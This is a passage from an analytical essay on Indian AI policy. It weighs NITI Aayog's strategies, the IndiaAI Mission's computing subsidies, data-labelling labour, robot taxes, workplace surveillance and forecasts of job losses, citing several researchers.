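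This reply is an inference, and it covers only part of the problem. The state has to hold medical and welfare records to provide services, and for those records Guha's alternative would depend on strong law and independent oversight. Guha has said that India lacks binding rules, and Pattanaik's proposal, a law that holds the state to the same standard as business, would supply some. Until India has such a law, the objection applies to any large public programme that uses personal data, including one designed on Guha's principles.

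### Whether the money would be well spent

Vipra also doubted that the government should spend heavily on computing. Capacity takes years to build, the state has to pay most of the cost in advance, and data centres use scarce water and electricity. In October 2024, Vipra recommended waiting for strong evidence that generative AI was useful. AI has since become so much more capable and widely used that this reason for waiting is now much weaker. The concern about hardware has held up better, because a useful technology can still be a bad purchase if the chips stand idle or researchers could have rented them for less. Kapur and Narayanan (2026), in *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical*, similarly warned governments, including India's, against thinking only about innovation and infrastructure.

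The AI Now Institute counted 656 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, in AIRAWAT, a modest public investment. The machines that Meta and Microsoft used to train their models had more than 10,000. AIRAWAT was probably too small for large models, but its prices were competitive and Indian start-ups got a discount. Chips were also so scarce that some firms might otherwise have had none.

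A defender of Guha could point out that the list also includes research and education, which cost less than chips if they go wrong. Vipra also wanted more public research, on new kinds of hardware and on approaches to AI other than deep learning, and complained that India was content to apply American-style chatbots to Indian problems. NITI Aayog's plan relied on public money too, so the risk of waste is not limited to public ownership. The public may be left with nothing when a subsidised start-up fails, whereas a failed public project can leave behind data, code and trained people, but only if the institution publishes its work.

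### The IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about ₹10,000 crore (roughly $1.2 billion), according to Vipra, who could not tell whether this overlaps with the ₹76,000 crore set aside for the semiconductor industry. *Can India's AI promise reach everyone?*, an article from the Indian economic research institute NCAER, reports that by late 2025 the mission offered more than 38,000 GPUs at subsidised rates and its data platform, AIKosh, hosted more than 1,500 public datasets. AIRAWAT had only about one-sixtieth as many GPUs. The mission also pays for retraining and for AI courses in small towns, which is part of the education Guha called for.

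NCAER describes this as deliberately "not a market-led model", with digital infrastructure as a public utility. By contrast, Joshi (2024), in *AI governance in India*, describes one strand of Indian policy as public infrastructure that enables "market-led AI production". The two descriptions are compatible, because the state makes computing cheaper than the market would and companies can use it to build products that they own and sell. Joshi also notes that the government has tried to nationalise datasets so that AI can analyse them, which changes who owns the data but still treats it as raw material. As Vipra summarises it, Joshi's work also shows that the way Indian policymakers talk about AI helps to privatise the state's administrative work.

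In 2023 the IT ministry's experts proposed a cluster of 25,000 GPUs, to be built with private companies for Indian start-ups. The AI Now Institute was sceptical of the plan before the cabinet approved the mission, because it expected the cluster to leave the distribution of power largely unchanged. It also observed that most Indian language models were built on American ones, which cheaper chips alone would not change.

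Public capacity means that public institutions can research, build, run and oversee AI themselves. A subsidised chip adds to this capacity if a university uses it to train a model of crop disease and publishes the result. If a start-up uses the chip for a product that it then sells to the state, the subsidy has mostly made the state a customer. The totals for GPUs and datasets don't distinguish these cases. That requires knowing who gets the computing time and what they owe in return, such as open models or a public share in the profits. Given its emphasis on start-ups and partnerships, the mission looks more like public support for private builders, though universities may gain a good deal from it.

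Vipra suggests a middle course, based on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system. UPI is only "quasi-public" because a group of large banks owns the company that controls it, under the central bank's authority. But it prevents any one company from monopolising digital payments, and Vipra wants more infrastructure of this kind, with more public control. Private firms would not own the system that everyone else has to use, but they would still build and sell many of the services, so this is a smaller change than Guha proposes.

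## What the strategy offers workers

The data marketplace would have needed many people to label scans, photographs and recordings. NITI Aayog saw this as an advantage because the work could employ some of the people who lost their jobs to automation. It discussed labelling more fully than any other new kind of work, and its plans for labelling give a good idea of what it thought workers needed.

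### Retraining and data labelling

NITI Aayog devoted a seven-page chapter, "Skilling for the AI age", to work. It worried mainly about outsourcing, because foreign customers were starting to automate tasks or bring them home. It also expected automation to cut jobs in farming and add them in construction, though it admitted that such shifts are very hard to predict.

Some of the strategy's figures made technology and office work look far more common than they are. The strategy repeated a NASSCOM forecast that by 2022, 46% of Indian workers would be in jobs that did not yet exist or that needed radically different skills. It also put 49% of the workforce in agriculture, so unless farming was about to change radically too, nine in ten other workers would have had to be in such jobs within four years. It said that outsourcing employed roughly 15% of the labour force. In a labour force of about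 500 million, that would be 75 million people, at least seven times as many as NITI Aayog, which wrote the strategy, counted in technology and customer services in 2025.

For people already in work, NITI Aayog wanted recognised certificates, online courses and public money for retraining. Its suggestions also included payroll taxes to fund training, a special tax on firms that spent too little on it, and subsidies for firms that set aside working time for it. For students, NITI Aayog proposed more applied teaching in schools and one-year AI courses for graduates in other subjects.

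Data labelling appealed to NITI Aayog because classifying images or transcribing speech takes little expertise. India could "exploit labour cost arbitrage" by doing the work for foreign companies more cheaply than they could at home, and the government might encourage this with tax holidays. NITI Aayog's model was Samasource, a company that had hired nearly 8,000 poor people in Kenya, Uganda, Haiti and India since 2008 and, according to NITI Aayog, paid them "living wages". That phrase is the strategy's only reference to what ordinary workers should earn, and NITI Aayog did not make a living wage a condition of the tax holiday. It did suggest pay that matched international standards for the leading academics it hoped to bring to India.

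Much of the labelling would go to anonymous people online, who might do it for money, as a game or out of goodwill. To check their accuracy, NITI Aayog planned to have several people label the same image, professionals verify samples, and the platform trace poor annotators. The plan included no checks on clients, such as a way for workers to appeal when a client rejects their work and refuses to pay.

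The strategy contains nothing on trade unions, collective bargaining or minimum pay. It also leaves out informal workers, who lack proper contracts or social insurance and make up most of India's workforce. NITI Aayog used the word "informal" for training institutes and data markets, but not for workers. It proposed a permanent taskforce of "all stakeholders" to track AI's effect on employment across the economy. The taskforce might have included unions, but its main purpose would have been to help the government decide which colleges and industries to support.

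NITI Aayog considered whether workers would have jobs and the right skills, but it hardly considered their pay or their say over how they work.

### Basic income and robot taxes

Guha thinks labour should be central to AI policy. In the 2019 abstract, Guha dismissed universal basic income and a robot tax, two popular remedies for automation, as "band aid measures". Universal basic income is a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work, and a robot tax is one that a firm pays when it replaces workers with machines. NITI Aayog's strategy had proposed neither, so the remark is about the wider debate.

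Guha does not explain the objection in the abstract, but the emphasis on power and ownership makes the reason fairly clear. Both measures redistribute some of the income from automation after companies have earned it, but the same people still own the machines and decide how everyone else works.

This is a little unfair to basic income. Someone with a guaranteed income can more easily refuse a bad job, and employers may have to improve conditions to keep staff. A small payment, however, would give workers little extra power.

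Another argument for a robot tax has little to do with redistribution. Barua (2026), in *The Case For a Robot Tax*, argues that India should use one to discourage automation where labour is plentiful and the productivity gain is small. Barua, formerly chief economist at HDFC Bank, relies on research by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that robots reduced employment and wages in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They call technology "so-so" when it replaces workers without creating much new work. Barua doubts that automating a textile production line would do India much good. By contrast, AI in public administration could free officials from drudgery to check how well policies are working.

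Low wages should already discourage needless automation. NITI Aayog wrote that self-driving vehicles made no economic sense in India because drivers cost so little, and suggested developing the technology for export. But Barua points out that AI companies may sell below cost at first to win a large market, in which case firms might automate even where wages are low.

A tax of this kind would be more than a superficial fix, because it would change which jobs firms automate. It would be hard to administer, since officials would have to decide which software counts as a robot and which automation is excessive. It also would not address how employers treat the workers they keep, which is the subject of much of Guha's later research.

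### Digital Taylorism

In the early twentieth century, Frederick Taylor argued that managers should time each part of a job, find the most efficient way to do it and make workers follow it. Digital Taylorism applies the same idea with software. In a call centre, for example, a program might measure how long each call lasts and how long an agent spends away from the desk. It turns these measurements into a score, compares it with a target and then directs the agent, perhaps by putting through the next call at once or prompting a different script. Managers punish low scores by cutting bonuses, assigning worse shifts or dismissing people.

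In his talk to the Internet Freedom Foundation on "The Automated Workplace: Digital Taylorism in India", Guha used the outsourcing industry as his Indian example. Companies there tried to record what employees did even when they left their cubicles or sat down. According to The Leaflet, Guha said monitoring gradually moved from the edges of the company to the inside, and from cameras to facial recognition and other biometric systems. The last stage was software that supposedly detects which employees are irritable or likely to harass a colleague.

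Guha's main claim was that this monitoring is unscientific and has nothing to do with productivity. Guha called it an "arbitrary terror mechanism" that keeps employees nervous by reminding them that someone is always watching. But when asked why companies report higher productivity, Guha replied that workers were under more strain and more afraid to complain. That reply fits the main claim only if "productivity" means a better way of working, rather than more output from the same staff. An employer may care only about output, so the stronger objection is that workers suffer for the increase. The Leaflet's account includes no figures from Indian workplaces, so it can't show how large the increase or the harm is.

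Guha also mentioned that workers had not always opposed Taylorism. Managers used to set pay arbitrarily, and workers thought that measuring their output would give them a basis for demanding higher pay. This suggests that measurement is less of a problem when workers can see the results, dispute them and use them in bargaining.

Guha has a stronger case in calling emotion detection a fraud. These systems infer what people feel from their faces, but people can smile when angry and frown when concentrating. A more powerful model may classify facial movements more accurately and still misidentify the feeling.

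Guha wants laws that set out how far employers may monitor their staff and what happens if they go further. In Guha's view, market pressure will not stop the technology, because the market brings it into workplaces. Guha also thinks nobody should use AI for policing, judging or making policy, or to hold workers to arbitrary standards. The Leaflet's report of the talk does not mention who would inspect workplaces or whether unions could veto a system.

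India has since passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. Roy and Das Sarma (2025), in *India’s fragmented landscape of AI regulation and governance*, write that it emphasizes consent, transparency and collecting no more data than necessary. The Act partly fills the gap Guha complained of. But consent means little to an employee who could lose a job by refusing, and rules on handling data don't settle how an employer may use a score.

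### Women and the AI industry

Mohla, Bagh and Guha apply the same approach to gender in their 2021 workshop paper, *A Material Lens to Investigate the Gendered Impact of the AI Industry*. They argue that researchers pay too much attention to bias in AI systems and too little to how the industry changes women's work. They collected no new data for this position paper and drew on existing surveys and research.

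Mohla and colleagues start their argument from the labelled data that machine learning needs. Producing it in-house is expensive, so companies divide the work into tiny tasks and pay for each one through online platforms. The workers are scattered and easy to replace, which makes it hard for them to bargain, and they get none of the leave or health benefits of ordinary employees. Mohla and colleagues think women lose most from this because women are less represented in unions and do more unpaid work at home. They expect more women to leave the workforce as platforms replace conventional jobs. They also cite an estimate by International Monetary Fund staff that digital technology put 11% of women's jobs at risk, a higher share than for men.

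The evidence that women leave is thin and comes mainly from a 2017 survey by the International Labour Organization (ILO). A third of the online crowd workers surveyed were women, and 15% of the women but only 5% of the men mentioned care work at home as a factor. A low share of women might mean that platforms deter them, but testing this would require a comparison with the share of women in the jobs that platforms replace. The figure on care could even point the other way, because online work may be the only paid work some women can fit around their children. The survey was also international, so it is weak evidence about India.

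Mohla and colleagues acknowledge that their paper is "nowhere near exhaustive" and present it as a call for research. Three years later, Mohla, Bagh and Guha made the same argument in *Thinking beyond Bias* (2024), again without new data.

Other research on Indian data workers is mixed. According to Roy and Das Sarma, they are generally young people with degrees, doing repetitive work that wastes their skills. Studies have also found insecure conditions and little legal protection. However, some labelling companies reportedly offer full-time contracts, salaries and training, and recruit educated women, the urban poor and young people from rural areas. The quality of labelling jobs therefore depends a good deal on the employer, and NITI Aayog's tax holiday could have gone to good or bad employers.

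### Independent evidence on jobs

The best independent support for Guha comes from Hammer and Karmakar (2021), in *Automation, AI and the Future of Work in India*. They compared the strategy sector by sector with research on the political economy of work in India. They concluded that NITI Aayog had not accounted for how capital accumulates, or for the inequality that comes from a large informal economy with too many workers and few chances to learn new skills. They therefore doubted that the policy would be effective.

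The strategy relies on retraining, but if there are more workers than jobs, training may change who gets a job without adding many jobs. The ILO's 2024 report on Indian employment, which Roy and Das Sarma summarise, found high and rising unemployment among well-educated young people. It also found that real wages for regular workers had stagnated or fallen, which better skills alone had evidently not prevented.

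Hammer and Karmakar give Guha less support on the scale of job losses. Mohla and colleagues expected AI to eliminate whole categories of jobs, whereas Hammer and Karmakar expected firms to adopt it in niches of manufacturing and services, with limited effects on overall employment. They called for studies of workplaces, which they had not done themselves.

The economist Ajay Shah had been even more optimistic in 2018, when he wrote in *AI revolution and jobs in India* that he saw "no looming threat of large-scale job loss". Shah was a professor at NIPFP, the institute where Guha spoke the following January. He argued that AI was only statistical modelling, that robots failed at simple tasks such as laying fibreglass mats on battery packs at Tesla, and that chatbots were nowhere near as good as Indian call-centre staff. He thought India's real problems were old ones, including infrastructure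 and labour law. Shah regarded labour law as an obstacle to investment, while Guha complains that the government has weakened it.

The point about chatbots is out of date because AI can now hold fluent conversations with customers and do much of the office work that India exports. This removes one of the main reasons for confidence about the outsourcing industry. Shah could still be right about jobs, though, because cheaper services can also increase demand.

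### NITI Aayog's plans since 2025

NITI Aayog has become much more worried about job losses. According to a Down To Earth column, NITI Aayog warned in its October 2025 report on technology services that employment in the sector could fall from 7.5–8 million to 6 million by 2031. Customer service jobs could fall from 2–2.5 million to 1.8 million. The column puts the possible loss at 2.7 million jobs, which matches the top of both ranges, while the bottom gives 1.7 million. Both figures assume that the government does not act quickly.

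NITI Aayog recommended an India AI Talent Mission, a national programme to prepare the workforce for AI. It blamed weaknesses in education and training and a shortage of AI specialists. Its account is more urgent than the 2018 chapter, but the remedy is much the same.

NITI Aayog's other report that month, *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025), was about the people the strategy had left out. Its foreword describes transforming the lives of India's 490 million informal workers as the biggest opportunity for AI. The chief executive, B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, wrote that every worker, formal or informal, should be a "catalyst" of progress as well as a beneficiary. The foreword treats the problem as how to get advanced technology to workers. Such technology may well help a self-employed carpenter find customers, but a construction labourer may have more need of a contract and a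 way to recover unpaid wages.

It is unclear how many people the plan is for. The eGrow Foundation, an Indian research organisation, puts the labour force at over 500 million and the informal share at 71.7%, or roughly 360 million people. The government's register of informal workers lists more than 310 million people. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, but with figures this uncertain, national estimates of jobs at risk deserve little confidence.

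Experts also disagree about what AI will do to these workers. The eGrow Foundation thinks that informality makes India exceptionally vulnerable to displacement. *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, a paper from the Indian research institute ICRIER, finds that the risk is limited for now in low-productivity sectors that employ many people. It warns that workers in these sectors could miss out on the gains from AI. ICRIER's view seems more likely to be right in the short run, because a street vendor, for example, has no employer who could save money by buying software. If so, losing a job to AI is a smaller threat to most Indian workers than AI raising other people's incomes but not theirs.

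NITI Aayog has partly answered the charge that it neglects workers, since it now forecasts job losses openly and has written a plan for informal workers. But its main proposals are still skills and access to technology, and neither gives workers much more power over wages or surveillance.

The ILO convention on decent work in the platform economy, which The Wire reports was adopted in June 2026, gives policymakers a model for going further. The Wire argues that technology firms and their data suppliers should have clear responsibilities towards the people who do data work. India could start by limiting the tax holiday that NITI Aayog proposed in 2018 to labelling companies that offer proper contracts and a living wage.
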